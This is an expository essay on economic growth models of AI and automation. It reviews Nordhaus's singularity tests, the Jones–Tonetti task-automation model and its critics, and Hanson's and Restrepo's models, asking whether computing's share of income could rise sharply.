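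However, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that σ between capital and labour is at most one today, and see the main question as whether AI will raise it above one. Bontadini and colleagues allow for the same possibility if AI takes over work that now requires human judgement. Estimates from data ending in 2019 or 2021 can't settle this question, because hardly any firms had AI that could do such work then.

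If σ does stay where most estimates put it, falling prices will lower computing's share, and automation will have to more than offset that for the share to rise. Suppose computing's relative price falls 30% a year for a decade, or about 35-fold. Raising the share from 3% to 30% requires s ÷ (1 − s) to grow 14-fold. Because the falling price reduces that ratio, automation alone would have to multiply it by about 26 if σ is 0.82, and by about 82 if σ is 0.5.

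## Nordhaus's model and the tests for an approaching growth explosion

If σ is above one, computing's share of the economy rises as computing gets cheaper, even without automation, and growth can eventually explode without technology improving any faster than before. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) built a small growth model to show how this could happen and proposed tests of whether the United States was on such a path. He circulated a revised version in 2017 and published the paper in 2021. By "singularity" he means growth that accelerates without limit. He dates it to the year in which growth passes 20%, a lower threshold than the 30% often used for explosive growth.

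### How steady progress leads to accelerating growth

In the model, firms produce everything with labour and information capital. (Nordhaus lumps all other inputs in with labour.) People save a constant fraction of output and invest it in more capital. Only capital gets better over time, and in the illustrative run each machine can do 10% more work every year. The number of workers stays the same, so output grows as follows:

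*output growth = capital's share of income × (10% + growth of the capital stock)*

If capital earns a third of income and the stock of machines grows 5% a year, output grows by a third of 15%, which is 5%. With σ at exactly one, capital's share would stay at a third and growth would stay at 5% forever. Nordhaus sets σ at 1.25 instead. The share then follows the price formula from the previous section, which looks like this when written in quantities:

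*capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)*

Effective capital is the number of machines multiplied by the work each one can do. The exponent is only 0.2, so capital's share moves slowly. In the first year, effective capital grows 15%, so the income ratio rises about 3% and capital's share rises from 33.3% to 34.0%.

But each small rise makes the next one larger. A higher capital share gives more weight to the fastest-growing input, so output grows faster. People save a constant fraction of output, so the stock of machines also grows faster, which raises capital's share again. The table applies these equations from the starting point above, assuming that 5% of machines wear out each year.

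| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 40 | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| 60 | 86% | 34% | 27% |
| 70 | 95% | 61% | 49% |

This is close to Nordhaus's own run, in which growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

Machines improve at 10% a year throughout. By the end, capital earns nearly all income and output is roughly proportional to effective capital. If the machines then stopped improving, growth would settle at a constant rate, because output per machine would stay the same and a constant saving rate would buy the same number of new machines per existing machine each year. Because they do improve, output per machine rises 10% a year, so the same saving rate buys more new machines per existing machine every year and the growth rate keeps rising.

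Wage growth also accelerates, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. Wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output, or 80% as fast when σ is 1.25. If σ is below one, capital's share and the growth of output per worker both fall towards zero, however quickly the machines improve.

A run this fast has to begin with information capital already earning a large share of income, but computing earns only about 3%. With σ at 1.25, raising that share to a third would require about 1.1 million times as much effective computing per worker. That would take about 100 years if effective computing per worker grew 15% a year, and about 34 years if it grew 50% a year, so the 70 years in Nordhaus's run should not be counted from today. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* also doubts the model's very high share of information capital, but doesn't think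 it changes the conclusion much.

### Six tests on American data

Nordhaus used the model to work out what an economy approaching a singularity would look like, and compared this with US data. The table lists the six tests from the 2017 revision.

| Test | What the data showed | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
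| Productivity growth is rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slightly in every period from 1960 to 2012 | Negative | None |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Up since 1960, but equipment down since 1990 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
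| Official statistics are hiding productivity growth | No general acceleration outside IT in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

The 2015 version had a slightly different list. Instead of the tests on σ and hidden productivity, it tested whether capital goods prices were falling at an accelerating rate and whether wage growth was accelerating. Both tests were negative.

The test for hidden productivity growth looks at industries that use computers. If official statistics understate how fast computers improve, an airline that buys better computers will seem to fly more passengers with the same inputs, and its measured TFP will jump. The same will happen in every industry that uses a lot of computing. Nordhaus ranked industries by TFP growth and found that only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out. The test catches errors in measuring the computing that businesses buy, but it misses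 errors in measuring consumers' computing purchases, which he estimated at only about 2.5% of GDP.

Nordhaus projected the capital share with a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. If the US share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it will reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. A straight line is a decent approximation here because, in the run tabulated above, the share rises by a fairly steady 0.7 to 1 percentage point a year even as growth explodes.

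### The share of information capital

The capital stock test bears most directly on computing's share. As an economy approaches the singularity, information capital should make up nearly all capital. Nordhaus measured information capital as a percentage of all private fixed assets, including houses, at current cost.

| Asset | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
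| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Nordhaus counted this as a positive result because information capital had grown since 1960, most strongly in intellectual property, which includes software, research and entertainment. Equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% of private assets in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. At that pace, their combined share would reach 80% in about 140 years.

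Even this weak pass seems to overstate the growth in computing's share. Equipment and software made up 5.2% of private assets in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012, so the computing part of the total hardly changed. Most of the increase after 1990 came from research, much of which, such as drug development, is not computing in the ordinary sense. With a narrower definition of information capital, the test would have been positive for 1960–1990 and roughly neutral afterwards.

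On the other hand, the 80% threshold is probably too high. It comes from capital's share of income, but Nordhaus applied it to a share of the capital stock. Computers have to earn far more per dollar of value than buildings do, so their share of income could be high while their share of the stock was still modest. At the rates in the first section's example, 45% a year for computers and 6% for offices, a capital stock of 30% computers and 70% offices would already get about three-quarters of its income from computers.

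Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were getting cheaper. Across as many as 90 categories of consumption since 1929, those with the fastest price falls tended to lose share slightly, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Some digital categories gained share instead. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell about 21% a year, yet its share of consumer spending rose almost 5% a year. The share of internet services rose about 25% a year. But consumer demand can't produce a singularity by itself in this framework, because at most it raises total growth to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

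### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who has his own model of growth with machine intelligence, replied to the 2015 paper in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He pointed out that the data contradicted four of the model's six predictions. He added that the best estimates put σ between capital and labour below one, a problem not included in that count. He accepted that many other models of a singularity were possible, but thought Nordhaus had set a good standard for them, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

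The point about σ is a more serious problem for the model than any of the failed predictions, because with σ below one the model produces stagnation rather than a slower singularity. Nordhaus seems to have taken the issue seriously, since he made σ the first test in the 2017 version, though he concluded that the data "speak softly if at all". He estimated σ at about 1.1 when he assumed that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 to 0.75 when he allowed for a steady drift towards one of them. The gap reflects the problem described in the previous section, that prices and quantities alone can't separate substitution from technical change. The larger surveys described there mostly support Hanson, as does the newsletter article *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, which puts most estimates well below one.

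The model needs a high σ between *information* capital and everything else, though, and estimates for all capital are only a rough guide to that. Nordhaus calculated σ for information-processing equipment from how its share of the capital stock changed as its price fell. He got 1.21 for 1965–2015, almost the same as the 1.25 in his simulation, but only 0.71 for 2000–2015. The calculation attributes every change in share to prices, so the 1.21 probably reflects a good deal of automation too. Still, anyone applying the model in 1999 would have had some reason to think it fitted.

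Hanson is right that this model, with one fixed σ above one, fails to describe the recent past. That is weaker evidence about a future in which AI can do work that no earlier machine could, since σ might then be different. His request for a better-fitting model is hard to satisfy. Jones and Tonetti's model fits both computing's rise before 2000 and its decline afterwards, but only because economists can choose the pace of automation to match. It could fit almost any history, so it isn't much of a test of whether growth will explode.

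### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a revised version of the tests and updates it monthly. The lab launched it in June 2026 as the "Takeoff Tracker" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab press release, 2026) and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It keeps Nordhaus's tests on productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The lab dropped σ and unmeasured productivity because it has no timely data on them, and the capital-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move.

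Nordhaus's own equations support that last decision. In the run tabulated above, the amount of capital adjusted for quality does rise relative to output, but ever more slowly, by 10% a year at the start and only 3.5% a year by year 70. If one counts machines without adjusting for quality, the ratio falls, because each machine produces more and more. Neither version shows the accelerating rise that Nordhaus tested for. (The official ratio, which adjusts for quality, has fallen slightly since 1960, so it still doesn't match the early years of the run.)

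The lab's new indicators include electricity generation, real interest rates and a "network-adjusted" capital share. The researchers calculate this share by tracing a dollar spent on a product through its whole supply chain to see how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. A figure of 100% would mean that machines make the product, its parts, and the machines that make the parts, with no human labour at any stage.

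Each indicator then goes through the same statistical procedure:

1. The researchers fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it.
2. They simulate many possible paths after 2019 with fluctuations of the same kind. These paths are centred on the trend's level in 2010, and do not continue the trend.
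3. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, from the 80th percentile it is mild evidence, and from the 95th it is strong evidence. Anything else is neutral.

On 1 July 2026 the ratings were as follows:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
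| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; real interest rates; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest such share in any sector; energy consumption |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), last updated on 10 August, still reports the ratings for May, when three indicators were rated mild and seven neutral.

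Six of the twelve indicators are rated mild or strong, whereas only two or three would be expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. Much of the excess comes from using 2010 as the baseline, which the lab chose deliberately because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence in itself. A share that has risen 0.3 points a year since 1997, without ever speeding up, would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026, and would be rated as strong evidence if its usual fluctuations were small. Both indicators rated strong fit this pattern. In its notes, the lab describes each as continuing a long-running upward trend and mentions no acceleration. The rating for information-processing equipment reflects a recovery, since its share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to the level of the early 2000s.

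Counting old trends makes some sense, because the early decades of Nordhaus's model run show a similar slow, steady rise in the capital share. But the capital share can rise for many other reasons. Nordhaus warned that the figure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and part of what the self-employed earn from their own work, and some economists think much of the increase is due to housing or measurement error. Higher profit margins would raise it too. Computing seems an unlikely cause, because its own share of income fell after 2000, when the overall capital share rose fastest. A rising capital share would be much better evidence of an approaching explosion if computing's share were rising with it.

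The neutral rating for electronics is probably more informative than either of the strong ratings. Growth explodes in Nordhaus's model because information capital produces more information capital and labour matters less and less. If that process had begun, we would expect to see it early in the industry that makes the hardware, but the network-adjusted capital share in electronics is flat or falling slightly.

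### How much warning the tests would give

Nordhaus thought that the shift of income away from workers would "flash warning signals" long before it was complete. That is true in his model, where growth takes some 50 years to reach 20% and the capital share rises the whole time. In a faster takeoff, the same statistics could easily arrive too late to give warning.

One reason is that Nordhaus projected past trends at a constant pace, which rules out the acceleration he was testing for. Information capital's share of the capital stock would take about 140 years to rise from 10% to 80% at its 1960–2012 growth rate of about 1.5% a year, but about 11 years at 20% a year. Investment can change pace that abruptly. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by five technology companies at 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33%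 in 2025.

Past trends also may not show how much the last human task matters. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when a plane goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. If an economy-wide takeoff works like this, productivity might grow at an ordinary pace until shortly before the last human task is automated.

Interest rates might give earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so lenders would demand a higher return. Nordhaus's equations imply that interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, because the return on each machine rises with its output, although he wrote that they would fall to zero. But real interest rates also rise for ordinary reasons such as government borrowing, and the lab rates them as only mild evidence.

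The lab's other indicators mostly measure effects that have already happened, and the lab averages them over a year. The ratings would probably start to change early in a ten-year takeoff, but they might not change until a one-year takeoff was nearly over.

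## Growth models in which unautomated tasks hold the share down

When σ is below one, better machines lower capital's share of income, so capital can keep its share only by taking over new tasks. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones cited earlier) and Xiaojie Liu (2024) showed that these two effects can balance, so growth and capital's share can both stay steady even though people still do much of the work. This roughly fits the United States, where capital earned 35% of private-business income in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023.

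The same balance matters for wages. Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, because the work that machines can't do becomes more valuable.

Jones and Tonetti extend this approach to measure past automation and to forecast how AI might affect growth. They warn in their 29 March 2026 version that the numbers may change, and Charles Jones has since shown revised ones.

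### How a task passes from people to machines

In the model, output requires a fixed list of tasks, and σ between them is 0.3, so plenty of one task makes up for very little of another. Within a single task, though, a machine can replace a person completely. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, and use a machine when

*machine's output ÷ machine's rental cost ≥ worker's output ÷ wage*

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and checks 60 forms an hour, so each form costs 50 cents. A machine that costs $10 an hour matches that once it can check 20 forms an hour, and the firm is then ready to switch. A higher wage could also lead the firm to switch.

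At that point the switch saves nothing, since a form costs 50 cents either way. The gain comes later. Once the machine's speed has doubled again, a form costs 25 cents, whereas a person would still be checking about 60 an hour. Jones and Tonetti therefore find that the act of automating adds nothing to productivity, but that it moves a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their accounting,

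*TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)*

The baseline includes the rate at which people improve at given tasks, plus other sources of growth such as better products. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation gives TFP growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and this difference accounts for nearly all TFP growth.

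No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool listed about 100 tasks that had been essential to an industry throughout the period and could in principle be done by people. It then estimated how much of each task machines had taken over by decade. Averaged across tasks, these estimates put the automated share for private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

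From this rate they work out how much people improved. As machines take over tasks, the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and with σ at 0.3 this raises measured labour productivity by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4% a year. Measured labour productivity grew only 2.3% a year, which leaves slightly less than nothing for the baseline. (The official figures had already removed the effect of better education.)

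The calculation also assumes that firms automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Chess and long calculations are hard for people and easy for computers, while evolution has made people very good at walking and seeing.

### What would have happened without new automation

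To see how much automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti kept the list of automated tasks as it was in an early year and let machines keep improving at their historical pace. The table gives the results for the last year of data, which is 2023 for private business, 2021 for farming and 2017 for the rest.

| Sector | Frozen in | Actual capital share | Share if frozen (at most) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
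|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 42.0% | About 0% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 65.5% | 12.7% | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 45.9% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 52.4% | 16.1% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 25.9% | 2.2% | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987 | 46.3% | 10.2% | 50% |

In the computer industry, capital's share would have fallen from nearly half of income to almost nothing within thirty years. These are shares of the income of firms that make computers, and the capital includes factories and chip-making machines, so they don't directly measure computing's share of the economy. But they show how strongly rapid improvement in machines lowers capital's share in this model.

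The experiment is somewhat artificial. If firms had been unable to use machines for new tasks, they would have had less reason to improve the machines, and capital's share would have fallen more slowly. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and treat the experiment as a way to account for past growth.

A related calculation shows that falling machine costs have offset nearly all of automation's effect on capital's share of income. A machine costs as much as the worker at the moment of the switch, so capital initially earns the same income from a newly automated task as labour did. Labour earned about 60% of income, and machines replaced it in 1.7% of its tasks each year, so automation moved about one percentage point of income from workers to owners of capital annually. Over 73 years that adds up to more than 70 points, but capital's share rose by only 7.

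### Two forecasts

The model's projections of the future also include research. A stock of ideas determines how productive machines and people are, and a constant fraction of output funds new ideas. Since research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, automating production automates research too. More ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

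Ideas also get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use a value from earlier research which implies that each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research.

The model has two runs, which differ in how fast machines improve. In the slow run, past patterns continue and machines gain 3.6 points a year on people. In the fast run, machines everywhere gain 9.5 points a year, as they did in the computer industry.

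In the slow run, growth of income per person rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, when income is only 13% above its old trend. (Jones and Tonetti date the 13% gain to 2060, but their growth rates imply about 2075.) In the fast run, growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If growth continues to accelerate at a similar pace after 2040, it passes 30% in the early 2050s.

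Jones presented newer figures in May 2026 and called the fast run "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Growth in that run now reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, while the slow run has hardly changed. The figures changed more between earlier drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti still put the gap between machines and the other sources of productivity growth at 5 percentage points or more.

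The fast run starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better read as ten and twenty years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened yet. Growth in the fast run more than doubles in twenty years and would then triple in little more than a decade, which is slow for a takeoff but very fast by historical standards.

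### Why one run explodes and the other doesn't

The two runs differ in Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of increasing returns. A 1% rise in total output funds research that eventually raises output per person by Φ%, and that extra output funds more research. Growth settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one, because each round is smaller than the last, and explodes if Φ is above one, because each round is bigger.

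The formula is

*Φ = ⅓ × (human gain + capital's share ÷ labour's share × machine gain)*

The factor of one third reflects how much harder ideas get to find, since research must grow 3% for ideas to grow 1%. Each gain is the percentage by which productivity in a task rises when ideas grow 1%. It is 0.5% for people and, for machines, about 4.1% in the slow run and 10% in the fast one. The ratio of shares, about 0.57 in the long run, appears because machines do only part of the work and because extra output also pays for more machines.

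These values give a Φ of 0.95 for the slow run and 2.06 for the fast one. Because 0.95 is just below the threshold of one, growth in the slow run does not explode. Instead, it settles after centuries at 19% a year if the population grows 1% a year. If capital's long-run share were 38% instead of 36%, and nothing else changed, Φ would be just over one.

That sounds like a serious weakness in the forecast, but it matters little for this century. The paper includes a rough formula for the time until growth explodes:

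*years to explosion = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)*

With Φ at 1.01 and growth at 2%, the formula gives 5,000 years. For the fast run it gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes closer to 40 because the formula leaves out the slow automation of the last tasks.

### Three endings for capital's share

The long-run outcome also depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions.

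| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks, permanently | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year |
| A fraction that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays at about 36% | Rises to 19% a year in the slow run, explodes in the fast one |
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

In the permanent case, Baumol's cost disease reaches its limit, and people earn all the income from the few tasks that remain scarce. The economy can then grow no faster than people improve at those tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's example, infinitely productive machines do 95% of tasks, which would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)). When σ is 0.3, output would be 3.6 times as large, about the same increase as 65 years of growth at 2%.

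If machines can do everything, output depends on capital alone, and growth explodes as it does in Nordhaus's model. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde writes that income in this case would become infinite in about two centuries if automation followed past patterns.

In the slow run, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a steady capital share today is almost no evidence about which outcome to expect. Decades of data could fail to settle whether every task will eventually be automated or some never will be.

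### From capital's share to computing's

The model predicts the share earned by all capital and does not separate computers from buildings or trucks, so it does not predict whether computing's part of capital income will grow. That part was roughly 7% in 2022, when computing earned 3.0% of private-business value added and capital as a whole earned about 42%.

If capital's share of income stays at 36%, computing's share can't exceed that. To reach 30%, computing would have to take five-sixths of all capital income, leaving only 6% of total income for buildings, vehicles, power stations and every other machine. A tenfold rise in computing's share is therefore hard to reconcile with a constant capital share. It fits more easily with full automation, but even then robots and factories might earn more than the computers that control them.

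One can also apply the model's logic to computing alone. Suppose the relative price of computing falls 30% a year and σ is 0.3. Falling prices would then reduce a 3% share by about 0.65 percentage points a year. Automation of every kind currently moves about one point a year from workers to machines, so computing would need about two-thirds of that shift to stay at 3%. At a share of 30%, computing would lose 5 points a year, and automation would have to run at five times its historical pace to keep the share there.

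These figures depend heavily on how fast prices fall. If prices fall 10% a year, the losses are only 0.2 points at a 3% share and 1.5 points at a 30% share. At either rate, a high computing share is harder to keep than a low one in this model, and a single burst of automation would raise the share only temporarily.

### How far to trust the estimates of past automation

The weakest part of the evidence is probably ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. An average over a list of tasks depends on how finely one divides the work. "Engine assembly" could be one entry or twenty, and splitting up the parts that machines do would raise the automated share even if nothing in the factory changed. Jones and Tonetti argue that counting tasks equally is right in their model because other terms capture each task's importance, but this doesn't determine what counts as one task. They plan to refine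 the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

In their own check, halving the automation rates cuts the gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The main historical finding, that growth comes from handing tasks to fast-improving machines, nearly disappears. In publishing and software, the minimum gap falls to −1.0, so machines there could have improved more slowly than people. That seems hard to believe for an industry that runs on computers, and it suggests that the halved rates are too low, at least there, or that σ is higher than 0.3.

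The choice of σ is connected to this problem because the accounting divides the automation rate by 1 − σ. A rate of 1.7% with σ at 0.3 gives 2.4%, and so does a rate of 0.85% with σ at 0.65, so we can't tell them apart from the history of productivity. Jones and Tonetti also try σ at 0.5 with the automation rate unchanged, and the baseline drops to −0.9% a year. That would mean that people got worse at their jobs or that something else dragged productivity down for seventy years. If σ is 0.5, as other estimates suggest, the automation rate was probably lower than ChatGPT's estimate.

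The same ambiguity affects the forecast. If σ is 0.3 but automation was only half as fast, and the rest of past growth came from sources outside the model's feedback loop, Φ falls to about 0.57. Growth would then settle at 1.3% a year instead of accelerating. So errors in the ChatGPT estimates could make the slow run either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### The fixed list of tasks

Jones and Tonetti include only tasks that existed throughout the period, and they treat new technologies as new ways of doing those tasks. They include tilling the soil, whether a person, an ox or a GPS-guided tractor does it, but not repairing computers. They made this choice partly because, with σ below one, adding another essential task can easily reduce output, which is an odd way to represent invention.

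New tasks and products could push computing's share either way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that new tasks in which people have an advantage restore demand for labour. That would hold computing's share down more firmly. But new products might need very little human work from the start, as a streaming service does compared with a chain of cinemas.

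Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient through the night or running a kindergarten class. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, agrees that some of these tasks may resist automation, but argues that an economy could expand enormously without them.

The model has a single kind of output, which households consume and firms invest, so building a chip factory requires the same mix of tasks as running a kindergarten. In reality, if robots could build chips, power stations and more robots, investment could grow very fast while care for the elderly hardly changed. GDP might still appear to grow slowly if households spent most of their income on human care, but computing's share of investment could rise sharply.

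### Whether AI changes the way research works

Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks the model explains past growth reasonably well but contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. Coey suggests several ways to update it.

One limitation is that new ideas in the model improve machines for all tasks at once, whereas real inventors target bottlenecks because solving them is more profitable. This incentive appears large in the model's own numbers. In 2023 people did 19% of tasks and earned 58% of income, so an average human task earned about six times as much as an average automated one. An inventor who can automate a human task therefore has a much bigger market than one who makes an existing machine slightly cheaper.

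*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) has a model in which capital's share rises even though σ is below one. Machines improve by learning from data, and when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. Machines doing newly automated tasks then keep up with the rest. As a result, the spread of automation raises capital's share by more than cheaper machines lower it.

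Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI can't make AI progress faster than plumbing or medicine. And AI might make research more efficient, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Ideas would then get harder to find more slowly than before. If doubling the stock of ideas required four times as much research instead of eight, Φ in the slow run would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. But by the rough formula, growth starting at 2% would still take more than a century to explode.

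Another suggestion is to add digital workers, a form of labour that firms can accumulate through investment. The model already covers part of this. Jones and Tonetti show that adding a new way of doing a task is equivalent to making machines or people better at it, so a digital worker that does a task more cheaply automates it. But one AI system might learn hundreds of tasks at about the same time, whereas most earlier machines did one or a few. The model could represent that only as a sudden jump in the automation rate.

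Finally, Coey questions the assumption that a machine either replaces a person in a task or has no effect on how well the person does it. If a lawyer works twice as fast with an AI assistant, a person still does the task, but productivity in it no longer grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti would presumably divide the lawyer's job into smaller tasks, some of which the AI has taken over. This works less well when the lawyer and the AI produce the result together than when the job divides neatly. Coey grants that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

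### How fast the remaining tasks could go

Most of the disagreement with McCluskey is about speed. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and thinks the model would produce roughly that under his assumptions. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. Bottlenecks such as energy would remain after that, but most would no longer involve human labour, so a low σ between human and machine tasks would stop mattering.

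In the model, this requires automation to speed up very sharply. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Historically, machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and at that rate it would take about 170 years for the human share to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of just over 4%, it would take about 70 years. For the share to fall to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

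McCluskey argues that the past is a poor guide because AI has become general-purpose over the last decade, and that the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show it. He points to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete, and expects the same pattern to extend to physical work. He seems right about the data, which don't cover what AI agents did after 2023. The extension to physical work is much more speculative, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, and progress there is weak evidence about how soon a robot could rewire an old building.

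Charles Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the breakthrough he dates to a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) likewise accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing rapidly but expects only a modest effect on total growth in the medium term. However, many office tasks don't have to meet the unusually high safety standard that self-driving cars do, so the delay for those tasks could be much shorter.

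In other models with bottlenecks, the speed of automation also matters most. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model, built around a network of innovations, in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

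## Growth models in which computing takes most of the income

If machines can do every task that growth depends on, the need for human work no longer limits machines' share of income, and labour's share can fall to zero. In most models of this case, growth becomes much faster and a large amount of income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. The share of that income that goes to computers, rather than to robots, factories and buildings, varies widely between models.

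### Hanson's machine workers

Robin Hanson, the economist who later criticised Nordhaus's model, had built one of his own in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001). Firms produce with labour, computers and all other capital. σ between these inputs is one, so each earns a fixed share of income however cheap it gets. In the numerical example, labour earns at least 25% of income, ordinary computers at least 2%, and other capital, which includes education and training, at least 50%. (Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, which leaves the other 23% unassigned.)

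Ordinary computers make workers more productive, but firms can also build computers intelligent enough to do the workers' jobs. At first these machines cost more than the work is worth, so firms don't build them, and wages rise with output per person. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually the machines are worth building. The workforce then grows as fast as people invest in more machines, and wages fall with the price of computers.

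Steady growth in the model is

*growth = (general technology + labour's share × population growth + computing's share × price decline) ÷ (1 − other capital's share − computing's share)*

If general technology improves 1% a year, the population grows 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous rate of about 35% a year), then with computing's share at 2%, output grows 2.07 ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Once machines do the work of labour, computing's share becomes 27% and population growth no longer affects the result. Output then grows 10.4 ÷ 0.23, or 45% a year, which is somewhat faster than computing improves and means that output doubles every 18 months.

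Computing's share of income therefore rises at least thirteenfold in this example, but it doesn't reach a majority. Labour's share goes to computing, while other capital keeps its half. The whole rise comes from automation, and cheaper computers matter only because they make machine workers affordable.

Hanson also tried a version in which jobs differ in how good people are at them relative to computers. In one example, people's advantage is three times as large in a hard-to-automate job as in an easy one, and output per person grows 22% a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. If all jobs together earn 27% of income, computing's share rises from about 7% to 20% in that time.

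The result depends on assuming that machines can replace people completely at a cost that keeps falling. The model does not predict when this would happen. Hanson mentioned that his earlier projection, based on trends in world growth, had the economy doubling every one to two years around 2025, but growth has come nowhere near that rate.

When technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate, the model becomes extremely sensitive to labour's share. Lowering that share from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and with a share of 24%, growth accelerates without limit. Labour's share has moved by more than that in many countries without any such effect, so this version is hard to believe as a forecast.

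### Bottleneck and supplementary work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that compute grows without limit and that people eventually know how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of it, which Restrepo calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even then, computers may not do everything, because some work may never be worth the compute needed to automate it.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if either output can't keep growing without more and more of it or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and its value stays within bounds. Crafts, hospitality and customer support might be supplementary, and he suggests academic economics might be too.

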